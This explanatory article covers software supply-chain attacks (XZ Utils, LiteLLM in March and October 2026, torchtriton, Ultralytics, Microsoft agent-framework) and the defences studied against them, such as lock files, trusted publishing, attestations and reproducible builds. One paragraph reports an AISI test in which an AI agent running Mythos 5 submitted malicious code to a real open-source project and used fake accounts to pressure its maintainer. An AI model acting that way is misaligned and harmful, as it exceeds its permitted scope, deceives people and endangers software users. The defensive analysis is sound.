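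Jia Tan could also have adapted if Debian had built from the repository. Vincent Bernat, a participant in the Debian discussion *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), argued that the attacker would then have put the build script there too. A reply suggested that building from the repository would still have helped, since more developers now build and test from it than from tarballs. Jia Tan's choice of the tarball suggests that the repository seemed riskier. How much riskier is hard to say, because the stray full stop was in the repository and went unnoticed.

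Other defences do not depend on where the trigger is. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes separating the phases of a build, so that test files are inaccessible while the program is compiled. This would have stopped the script from reaching its payload, though an attacker who knew of the rule could have looked for another hiding place. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had AI models summarise the differences between a clean liblzma and the backdoored one. GPT-5 judged the change malicious, while the smaller GPT-5 mini, working from its own summaries, judged it benign. The backdoor had been widely known for over a year by then, so GPT-5 may have recognised it from its training data.

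In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) present Lily, a tool that runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and flags unusual new behaviour. It detected 90% of backdoors in test commits and 83% in test releases. They conclude that Lily would probably have prevented three historical attacks, but XZ is not one of them. This is unsurprising, because randomly generated inputs have practically no chance of including a message that can only be created with the attacker's private key.

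### Luck and openness

Many commentators attribute the discovery to luck. The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund spotted the backdoor "inadvertently", and Kokkonis and colleagues say that only luck and manual review stopped known attempts of this kind. Kekäläinen believes the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years without the slowdown.

Others saw a success for open source. Lins and colleagues call it a major strength that experts of many kinds could examine the case together. The experts also worked quickly. Florian Weimer had isolated the malicious code before Freund published, and three days later Cox had reconstructed more than two years of emails and commits using only public records. Kekäläinen, though pessimistic about detection, argues that people can trust only open-source software, because nobody outside a closed-source company can check how it has cleaned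 up after an intrusion.

Open source helped Freund less in noticing the problem than in diagnosing it. He found the slow code by measuring a compiled program while it ran, which he could also have done with closed software. The public source then let him establish that the delay came from an attack, that the malicious code came from the project itself, and that the Jia Tan account was responsible. With a closed product, he might have reported only a performance problem, and Jia Tan might have handled the report.

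Freund was not the only person to notice something, so the role of luck is also easy to exaggerate. Gentoo users reported crashes on the day 5.6.0 appeared, though these came from an ordinary bug in the ifunc code. From 4 March, Red Hat's systems showed Valgrind errors in the function through which the backdoor started. Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, then quietly replaced the two test files and released version 5.6.1. Meanwhile, a developer trimming systemd's dependencies had proposed that its library stop loading liblzma, and the maintainers agreed on 5 March. Once distributions adopted that change, the backdoor would have lost its route to SSH. Cox cites security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that this deadline made the attacker hurry.

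Several groups came close to finding the backdoor within five weeks, as Raymond would have predicted of a program with many testers. But they were reacting to the delay and memory errors it caused, and a more carefully written backdoor without those symptoms would have given none of them a reason to investigate.

### The hypocrite-commits experiment

Collin was a single reviewer who trusted the author. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota had earlier tested the opposite case, in which strangers send flawed code to a large, well-staffed project, the Linux kernel. In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* (2021), they called their patches "hypocrite commits". Each one fixed a small, real bug in a way that introduced a more serious flaw. They first used an analysis program to find three places in the kernel where a vulnerability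 lacked only one condition, which an innocent-looking fix could supply.

In *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)*, the researchers explained that they sent the patches by email and planned to warn any maintainer who approved one, so that the flaws would never enter the kernel. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board later reviewed all the university's contributions. None of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. LWN, quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, counted five patches from two fake accounts. Three contained real bugs, and the maintainers rejected all three, though not always because of the bug.

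This is mildly encouraging for reviewers, but Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, objected that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. A larger repeat is unlikely because the kernel developers had not agreed to take part, and the university apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering* (2021). The result is also little evidence about a case like XZ, because Jia Tan had permission to merge code and publish releases without the approval that a stranger's patch needs.

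In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an AI agent running Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. During the test, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, but AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that in several cases the margin was "narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

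### What distributions changed

Debian responded on 28 March by replacing version 5.6.1 with the older 5.4.5, and two days later it stopped building packages to reinstall its build machines. Arch switched to building XZ from the repository, and the operating system Haiku switched to repository snapshots. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, postponed a planned release because it could not yet rule out that the backdoor had affected other packages during compilation, according to Wikipedia's *XZ Utils backdoor*.

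Collin published a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024 and removed the ifunc code. He left the malicious test files in the repository's history and explained on his page *xz backdoor* that they are harmless without the trigger. He also stopped including some generated documentation in the tarballs, partly to reduce the number of generated files.

Some developers have tried to make the tarballs checkable. PostgreSQL, Freund's project, generates its tarballs reproducibly, so anyone can confirm that they came from the repository. Simon Josefsson's *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* describes a similar approach for other projects, which would let auditors focus on the source code. Malka submitted his double build to NixOS as a permanent safeguard. These measures depend on individual projects or distributions adopting them.

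Debian's general rules had changed little by October 2025, when Kekäläinen audited its XZ package. About 93% of Debian's source packages were in its public repositories, but Debian did not require this, and no system enforced that the package users received matched its repository. Debian also did not routinely verify that the source code in its packages had come from the original projects. Kekäläinen had seen packages whose maintainers had made the "original" tarball by hand because that was easier than configuring the automatic download. He knew of no malicious cases, but feared that Debian could contain similar undetected backdoors.

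## LiteLLM, compromised twice in 2026

Attackers used stolen maintainer rights to compromise the AI gateway LiteLLM in March and October 2026. Jia Tan, by contrast, worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before using a maintainer's rights to publish a backdoor. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malicious code was only in the files that users installed, not in the official source code.

### A gateway full of keys

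LiteLLM gives programmers one format for calling more than 100 language-model services, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. Many companies also run it as a central server that gives each team its own access key, tracks spending and forwards requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon.

To do this, the central server needs the company's real keys for all those providers. Park (2026) explains in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean account of the October attack, that the server keeps them in a database. Anyone who takes over one LiteLLM server therefore gets the keys to every model account behind it, and can run expensive models at the company's expense. This seems to have been part of the motive in October. Jensen and Wang (2026) report in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the attacker searched LiteLLM's internal systems mainly for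 keys to AI providers.

Stolen credentials also lead to further attacks. A developer's machine may hold tokens (long passwords for programs) that allow uploads to PyPI or changes on GitHub. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which attackers use these tokens to put malicious code into another popular package, which then steals more tokens. LiteLLM was one of the packages in such a cycle.

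### March: a stolen upload token

The attack reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. A group called TeamPCP had broken into Trivy's release system. Trivy's developers disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they missed some, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. On 19 March the group published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. It also redirected to malicious code nearly all version labels of the ready-made step that runs Trivy on GitHub's build service. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* counts 75 of 76 labels, while Pluto's report counts 76 of 77. The malicious code collected passwords and tokens before letting the real scan run, so the builds looked normal.

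LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy as a security check, and its script always installed the newest version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two other causes: all the build steps shared one environment, and the long-lived token for publishing to PyPI was stored there. Trivy could therefore read the token, although it only needed to read the code.

On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They bypassed LiteLLM's build process and its GitHub repository, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Anyone who installed LiteLLM from the repository was therefore safe. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were also safe because LiteLLM did not build the image from the PyPI package.

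Both versions searched the machine for passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in `proxy_server.py`, part of the gateway, so it ran only when someone ran that part. Version 1.82.8 added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which let the malicious code run even if no one did.

Python looks for files ending in `.pth` every time it starts. These files mainly list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", a feature some legitimate tools use for set-up. A package that installs such a file can therefore run code whenever any Python program starts in the same environment, even one that never uses the package. The installer pip is itself a Python program, so a victim who uses it to replace the bad version starts the malware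 again. After the October attack, which used the same feature, Park told victims to delete the malicious files by hand before reinstalling.

### How many users took the newest version

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. Its staff used this figure to estimate how many users install whatever version is newest:

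1. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so this is about 1,490 to 1,980 installs a minute.
2. In 152 minutes one would therefore expect roughly 226,000 to 302,000 installs of all versions together.
3. The 119,000 malicious downloads are 53% of the lower figure and 39% of the higher one, which PyPI rounds to between 40% and 50%.

The other installs must have been pinned, meaning set to a particular older version. The estimate assumes a constant install rate, but 24 March was a Tuesday, and automated builds probably run more often on working days than at weekends. If so, the true share of unpinned installs was lower. Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month, or about 22 million a week, which lowers the share to 36%. Even so, at least a third of installs apparently ran new code that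 nobody on the user's side had chosen.

LiteLLM estimated a much shorter exposure time, about 40 minutes. The download count makes this hard to believe, because at PyPI's highest average rate, users would have installed about 79,000 copies of all versions in that time, well below the number of malicious copies alone. PyPI also has its own records of the upload and the quarantine. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice, telling everyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

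Thirteen users reported the malware to PyPI. The first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI acted on it 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

### Lock files and waiting periods

PyPI recommends two ways for users to avoid a malicious new release. The first is a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application needs, including transitive dependencies. The installer then refuses any file with a different hash. A list of versions without hashes, such as the output of `pip freeze`, does not count as a lock file.

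A lock file protects an application only until somebody updates it. A developer who updated one at noon on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM package, and every colleague who then installed from that lock file would have got the same package.

Waiting periods give researchers and PyPI's staff time to find and remove malware before users install it. For example, a user can set the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM releases of March and October within hours, so a three-day wait would have blocked both. That wait would have been too short for the XZ backdoor, which Freund disclosed 34 days after its release.

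Malware could still be found if everyone waited to install new releases, because security companies scan new packages as they appear, without depending on ordinary users to install them first. In October, one of these companies reported the malicious LiteLLM after 27 minutes.

More seriously, a waiting period also delays fixes. In May LiteLLM announced that it had patched 89 vulnerabilities in four weeks. On 14 October Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, reported that LiteLLM users should patch immediately, and one week later the newest LiteLLM release was malware. Users who always updated at once would have installed it, but always waiting would have left them with known flaws for longer. PyPI's answer is to exempt security fixes from the waiting period. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, do this by default, and PyPI advises everyone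 who sets a waiting period to scan for known vulnerabilities as well.

On 27 October, LiteLLM (2026) announced a private registry that gives organisations with access to it fixes for the most severe flaws before the patch becomes public. It argued that, with AI agents, a public patch can give attackers "an immediate blueprint" for exploiting the flaw. Early access shortens the time in which attackers can study a patch that those organisations have not yet installed. However, users of the public version meanwhile run code with a flaw that LiteLLM has already repaired for others, and they cannot read about it.

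### Trusted publishing

In March the attackers needed only one secret, a token that worked from any computer until somebody revoked it. Trusted publishing removes that token. It works as follows:

1. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository, and which automated workflow in it, may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the hosting service, usually GitHub, gives it a signed identity token that names the repository, the workflow and the commit.
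3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks the signature and compares the names with the maintainer's entry.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within minutes.

With this arrangement, there would have been no PyPI token for the malicious Trivy to steal. The defence is incomplete, because malicious code inside the publishing workflow could still request a short-lived token and use it immediately, so projects also need to keep tools such as scanners separate from the publishing steps.

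LiteLLM paused releases for a week and rebuilt its release process. The first version from the new process, 1.83.0, came out on 30 March. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia lists trusted publishing, isolated environments for tests and scans, and a separate repository for the release workflow as parts of the new process. LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images.

### Provenance attestations

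Trusted publishing tells PyPI where an upload came from. A provenance attestation lets users check this too, and it uses the same kind of identity token:

1. The workflow computes the hash of the finished wheel and creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. Sigstore, a free signing service, checks the workflow's identity token and issues a certificate that links the public key to that workflow for a few minutes.
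3. The workflow signs a statement containing the wheel's name and hash, and then discards the private key. A transparency log, a public record to which anyone can add but from which nobody can quietly delete, keeps an entry for the signature.
4. PyPI checks that the attestation fits both the file and the registered publisher, and offers it for download beside the wheel.
5. A user, or a tool acting for the user, verifies the signature and compares the named repository with the one the package should come from.

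A missing attestation can also be a warning. If a project normally publishes through its workflow and one release has no attestation, somebody probably uploaded that release another way. This would not have helped in March. LiteLLM had been publishing from the build service CircleCI with a stored token, so its genuine releases had no PyPI attestations either.

SLSA, the industry framework, grades builds by how far users can trust such statements. The first build level requires a statement of provenance to exist. The second requires the build service to sign it, so that an attacker can't simply write a false one. The third requires the service to isolate each build from the others and to keep the signing keys out of reach of the project's own build steps. None of these levels requires the source code to be harmless. When LiteLLM announced its new process, it listed SLSA provenance only as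 a plan.

### October: the official pipeline

The second attack started with a mistake in a public repository. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file containing the master key for one of the company's internal systems. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and put the exposed keys on a list for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, and overwriting a commit does not delete copies that others have already made.

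The key gave access to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed it on GitHub. For this, the company had given the platform an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. GitHub treats such tokens as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker needed no second proof of identity. Park reported that LiteLLM first suspected the token had leaked through an internal server's logs. LiteLLM corrected this account on 23 October.

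The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack to the minute, and Jensen and Wang also report when LiteLLM noticed it.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | The master key appears in a public repository |
| 10 October | The attacker uses it to take the owner's GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The attacker runs workflows that leak the tokens of two engineers, and deletes the records minutes later |
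| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection of the release repository and changes where it fetches the source code |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the Docker images |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of it |
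| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the images from Docker Hub, the main registry for them |

LiteLLM's release workflow normally fetched the source code from `BerriAI/litellm`. In October the attacker added a hyphen to that name, so the workflow fetched from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a lookalike repository with the malware added. The official pipeline then built the release from that code, including the Docker image. The official Docker image had been safe in March because the attackers bypassed the pipeline.

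The malware stole credentials, including the provider keys in a gateway's database. On Linux and macOS, it also installed a backdoor that fetched new instructions every hour. Park cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. That figure includes downloads by mirrors and build systems, so the number of infected machines was probably smaller.

### The relaxed approval rule

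LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and a special account, which worked only from one physical device in the company's office, to approve it. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to speed up a series of releases and bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

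The relaxed rule may have made little difference. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and they believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The attacker also tried to get the change to the release repository approved in the regular way, failed because few people could approve changes there, and then used the owner's token to switch the protection off. This conspicuous step happened at about three in the morning in California, whose time zone LiteLLM uses in its reports, and nobody stopped the release in the 31 minutes or more that followed. If the attacker had needed to remove the rule as well, that log entry might also have gone unnoticed.

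Requiring two people to agree protects against one dishonest or careless person. But GitHub identifies only accounts, so one thief with tokens for two accounts counts as two people. The physical device in the office was a better safeguard because nobody could copy it over the internet, though it too depended on a setting that the owner's account could change.

### Whether the release had a valid attestation

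LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. LiteLLM also signs its Docker images, and "signed" may refer only to those, so it is unclear from this wording whether the wheel on PyPI carried an attestation.

If the pipeline did attach an attestation, it was almost certainly valid, because the real workflow had produced the file in the real release repository. The attestation would have named that repository rather than the one that held LiteLLM's source code. This kind of attestation identifies the repository where the workflow runs, and LiteLLM had kept its release workflow separate from its source since March. The signatures on its Docker images now work the same way. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users who verify the image of a December version should expect the signature to name a workflow in `BerriAI/project-releaser`.

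The SLSA format has a field for other sources that a build fetches, but completeness is best effort, so the attestation would not have had to name either `BerriAI/litellm` or the lookalike. The separation that LiteLLM introduced to protect its release credentials thus made the attestation less informative about the source.

After the attack LiteLLM removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation, revoked its tokens and replaced its image-signing key. Since 15 November its workflow has signed images with short-lived certificates instead of a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but it would probably not have exposed the October images, because the attacker never needed to steal the key.

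### What each check would have found

The two LiteLLM attacks look alike in a source code review but quite different when the reviewer checks where each file came from.

| Check | March: 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | October: 1.107.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the official source code | Nothing, because it was clean | Nothing, because it was clean |
| Looking for an attestation | None, but genuine releases had none either | If there was one, it was valid and named LiteLLM's release repository |
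| Comparing the wheel with the official source | Malicious code in `proxy_server.py`, and in 1.82.8 an extra `.pth` file | Three extra files |
| Rebuilding from the official source | A wheel without the malware | A wheel without the malware, once the rebuilder had found the right commit |

Comparing PyPI releases with their corresponding commits would have been fairly easy in March. LiteLLM did this after the attack for its 20 previous releases, from 1.81.3 to 1.82.6, and all of them matched. A service running the same comparison on every new upload could have flagged 1.82.7 within minutes.

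By October, LiteLLM was partly written in Rust and published as seven wheels for different kinds of computer, which makes a full comparison harder. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the source archive that accompanied the wheels with LiteLLM's public history. The version label 1.107.0 in the repository pointed to a commit marked as version 1.108.0. The archive instead matched a commit made almost two hours later, apart from five edited files.

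Four of those edits only added a line about a readme file, and LiteLLM's genuine releases had the same edits. The fifth edit added one line, `data = "cook"`, which told the build tool to copy a folder named "cook" into the wheel. That folder was missing from the archive, so this line was the archive's only visible trace of the malware. The wheels' lists of contents included three phantom files, meaning files with no identical counterpart in the repository. One was a 12-byte `.pth` file.

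Singh published this analysis on the day of the attack, which shows that an outsider can make such a comparison quickly once they have a reason to look. An automatic check would have had to flag the line about "cook" while ignoring the readme edits and the misplaced version label.

As with XZ, a rebuild helps only if the rebuilder chooses the source code independently. Someone who copied LiteLLM's release settings on the morning of 21 October would have fetched the lookalike repository and reproduced the malware. An attestation can identify the commit to start from, but here it would have pointed to the release workflow.

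### Torchtriton, 2022

Attackers have reached users of other AI packages without touching the packages' source code. In December 2022, the experimental versions of PyTorch published every night depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers distributed from their own server. They had not registered the name on PyPI, and on 25 December somebody else uploaded a malicious package there under that name. When users installed the nightly version, pip looked in both places and took the package from PyPI. Security researchers call this attack dependency confusion.

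The false torchtriton collected SSH keys, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder and information about the machine, and sent them out disguised as requests for internet addresses. The PyTorch developers learned of it on 30 December. They renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI. PyTorch's stable versions were unaffected.

Nobody had changed the real torchtriton, so its source code and official file would have passed inspection. A lock file with hashes made before 25 December would have stopped the attack, because the attacker's file had a different hash. But people who install nightly versions want the newest code every day and are the least likely to use a lock file.

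### Ultralytics, 2024

The attack on the image-recognition package Ultralytics had two rounds, which resemble the two LiteLLM attacks in reverse order. The attackers first proposed a change to the project on GitHub and hid a command in the name of its branch. One of the project's workflows inserted this name into a command of its own, which ran the attackers' code. In its advice to maintainers after the LiteLLM attack, PyPI still warns against workflows that strangers can trigger with text they choose.

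The attackers then poisoned the build cache, as Pohl and colleagues describe. On 4 and 5 December 2024, the official workflow published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which secretly mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Ultralytics used trusted publishing, and both versions had genuine attestations naming the right repository. SLSA's third build level would have ruled out this method, since it forbids one build from altering another's cache.

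Two days later the attackers published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old PyPI token, which they had stolen in the first round and the project had not revoked. These versions had no attestations, so a user who required them would have rejected both releases. The project had adopted trusted publishing, but the older method of publishing with a token still worked.

### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

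Less than four weeks after the second LiteLLM attack, somebody published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source package for building AI agents. Versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 appeared on PyPI 33 minutes apart on 17 November, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026). Both used a `.pth` file to start a program that stole credentials, and the program had a different name in each version. PyPI had quarantined both versions by the next day, but it was still unclear then how the attacker had gained permission to publish.

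On a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, this program also requested new access tokens from the cloud service. The usual advice is to replace every stolen password, but SafeDep's researchers pointed out that changing the stored passwords does not cover those tokens.

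## Reproducible builds in Debian and NixOS

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a program can contain a backdoor even when every line of its source code is clean. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, he described hiding one in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code:

1. Thompson changed the C compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login program and, while translating it, added a secret password that always worked. Anyone who read the compiler's source could still have noticed this.
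2. He added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new copy of itself.
3. He compiled this version once, installed the result, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs was now clean. But whenever somebody rebuilt the compiler, the installed copy put the two changes back, and every login program it compiled accepted the secret password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." In 2023, Russ Cox, who later wrote the XZ timeline, obtained the original code from Thompson, about a hundred lines, and published it.

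### How a rebuild exposes tampering

Most attacks on builds and finished files, such as those on Ultralytics and LiteLLM, are simpler than Thompson's. Independent rebuilding can expose them:

1. The distributor records the exact source code, the build instructions and the build environment, including the versions of the compiler and libraries.
2. Several people who don't depend on one another recreate that environment and build the program again.
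3. Each of them computes the hash of the result and compares it with the hash of the distributed file.
4. If the hashes differ, somebody looks for the reason, usually with diffoscope. This tool unpacks archives inside archives, chooses a suitable comparison for each type of file, and shows where the two builds differ.

If all the hashes match, an attacker would have had to compromise every builder in the same way.

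A mismatch is usually harmless. Suppose a build script writes the current time into the program, as a number of seconds since the start of 1970. Two people build the same source one minute apart. Real hash functions are far more complicated, but a toy one, the remainder after dividing by 97, is enough to show the effect:

| Builder | Time from the clock | Toy hash | Time from SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH | Toy hash |
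|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1767225600 | 60 | 1767222000 | 49 |
| Second | 1767225660 | 23 | 1767222000 | 49 |

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is a setting that gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the clock. Here both builders set it to the time of the last commit, so their files and hashes match. The setting works only with tools that read it, and it doesn't fix other differences. For example, if two computers list a package's files in different orders, the build tool also has to sort them before packing.

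Such small repairs can have a large effect. Pohl and colleagues describe an experiment in which none of the sampled Ruby packages built reproducibly at first, but 97.1% did after the researchers set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. The same setting did not help Python packages, which stayed at 12.2% until the researchers also made pip assign predictable file permissions, raising the rate to 98%. Debian's strip-nondeterminism tool removes variable data after the build, but its developers have to know in advance where such data occurs.

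### Debian's results

Debian's developers have worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. *reproduce.debian.net* (Holger Levsen, 2026) reports 4,347 related bugs that they and others had fixed. The project now runs two kinds of test, and their rates are easy to confuse.

The older one is a stress test that builds each package twice, varying conditions such as the date and the folder, to find anything that could make builds differ. Reproducible Builds, the project behind both tests, lists 36,485 of about 38,200 packages (95.4%) in Debian's next release, "forky", as reproducible on amd64, the architecture of ordinary Intel and AMD processors.

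The newer test, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the files that Debian actually distributes, under the conditions in which Debian built them. Levsen presented these results on 9 May 2026:

| Debian version | Architecture | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| forky (next release) | Independent of processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky | amd64 | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky | arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
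| trixie (current release) | Independent of processor | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie | amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie, security updates | amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

For the first row, *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (Benoît Sibaud, 2026) gives the underlying counts a few days later as 23,371 successes and 414 failures. The amd64 row for forky implies roughly 18,000 packages. The security updates had the lowest rate in the table, but with fewer than 100 packages, a handful of failures changes the rate considerably.

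Some Debian developers call the newer test the easy one. Paul Gevers, of Debian's release team, replied that it is also the test that matters to users, because it concerns the files they install.

More than one person needs to run an independent check. Rebuilderd, the rebuilding software, is free for anyone to install, and Levsen appealed for more instances, asking the audience "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" Levsen knew of five or six instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora.

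New Debian packages normally start in a branch called unstable and then move to testing, from which the developers make the next release. Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has also stopped new packages from moving to testing if nobody can reproduce them (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also stops updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible.

Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible may stay for now. Maintainers can request exceptions, and the release team can ignore results from particular architectures. Levsen expects Debian's formal policy to require all packages to be reproducible in 2027, but considers 100% "a political decision and nothing technical". The project could reach 100% by removing the last unreproducible packages, though users presumably need some of them.

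### Rebuilding six years of NixOS packages

Debian has strict packaging rules, so its results might not carry over to a larger and less uniform collection. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on nixpkgs, the package collection of the Linux distribution NixOS. They rebuilt 709,816 packages from 17 snapshots, spaced about four months apart from July 2017 to April 2023. They compared each result byte for byte with the file that NixOS's build service had made at the time.

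More than 99% of the packages still built in every snapshot. Apart from a sharp drop in June 2020, between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, and the rate rose over the period even as the collection grew. The researchers traced the drop to a pip update that changed how pip compiled Python files. The share of reproducible Python packages fell to 6% in that snapshot, then recovered to 98% by April 2023. Haskell packages stayed at around 60% or lower because of a long-standing problem in the Haskell compiler. A single tool can therefore make thousands of packages unreproducible even when their own code is fine.

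Malka and colleagues searched the diffoscope output for common causes. Build dates appeared in 14.8% of the packages that differed, environment variables and random build identifiers in 2.2% each, and details of the build machine in 1.3%. Together these causes explained only about a fifth of the failures. Levsen's list of common reasons, by contrast, starts with "timestamps, timestamps, timestamps". One likely reason is that Nix sets SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH by default, which removes many build dates.

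The repairs were mostly accidental. In a random sample of 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, 93 did not mention reproducibility, and 76 were routine updates to a newer version.

*A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) is a longer study, covering 29 snapshots from 2015 to 2024. The reproducibility rate rose from 35% in the early years to 93% in 2024. Nix used the same basic design throughout, so the design alone can't explain the high recent rates. Much of the rise probably came from years of repairs to compilers and other shared tools.

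### Why central build records help

Debian's build machines write a `.buildinfo` file for each package, listing the exact version of everything installed during the build, so rebuilders do not have to guess which compiler version was used. Rebuilderd uses this list to assemble the same environment from old packages and then repeats the build.

Nix records the build environment before building. A Nix recipe specifies the source code, dependencies and build script. Nix computes the output folder from these, so a change to any of them gives a different folder. The build runs in a sandbox, where it can't use software that the recipe doesn't list. *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, sampled about 7 million recipes and could recreate the environment in 99.99% of cases.

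PyPI and npm have no such records. Solarin and colleagues write that a package can be reproducible without being verifiable, because even when the build is deterministic, an outsider cannot recover what went into it from the published file. When two tools rebuilt popular PyPI wheels, fewer than one in five came out byte-identical, according to the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026).

### Two answers to Thompson

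None of these rebuilds would have exposed Thompson's backdoor. Debian's rebuilders install the same compiler package that Debian used, and Malka and colleagues downloaded each package's original build environment from NixOS's servers. If that compiler contained the backdoor, the original build and the rebuild would both contain it, and their hashes would match.

David Wheeler, who also wrote the guide to secure programming, published a test for this case in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code *s*. The test needs a second, unrelated compiler, T:

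1. Compile *s* with A and confirm that the result is A again. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor passes this step.
2. Compile *s* with T. The result, B, is a different file from A, because T generates different machine code. But it should behave as *s* prescribes.
3. Compile *s* with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A.

If A does not have the backdoor, A and B are two versions of the same program and must give the same output for the same input, so C is identical to A. If A has the backdoor, A adds it when compiling *s* and B does not, so C differs from A.

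Wheeler's first trial, on a small C compiler called tcc, produced a mismatch caused by ordinary bugs. In a 2009 dissertation, Wheeler used Intel's closed-source compiler to check a version of GCC, the main open-source compiler. The checking compiler can be closed, slow or faulty in other ways, as long as it compiles the source code correctly and doesn't contain the same backdoor. The test also relies on the computer and the comparison program being trustworthy, and it proves only that the compiler being checked matches its source code, which somebody still has to read.

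Bootstrappable builds avoid the suspect compiler altogether. Developers start from a program small enough for a person to check its bytes by hand, and use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source. Each tool then builds the next, in a chain that runs through a simple C compiler and an old version of GCC to a modern one. In 2023 the developers of Guix, a distribution that works much like NixOS, completed such a chain from a starting program of 357 bytes.

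Guix still used a prebuilt copy of the programming language Guile to run the steps, and the process ran on an existing Linux kernel and processor. The chain also contains far more source code than one person could review. The chain rules out a backdoor inherited from an old compiler binary, but not one written into the source code of a tool in the chain.

### Compromised sources and installers that don't ask

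A build can be reproducible even when its source code is malicious, as the XZ backdoor showed. Rebuilders can also repeat an honest mistake, such as using the wrong library. The June report of Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a proposal by Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki to record which files a build actually reads, so that an outsider can check the inputs without rebuilding.

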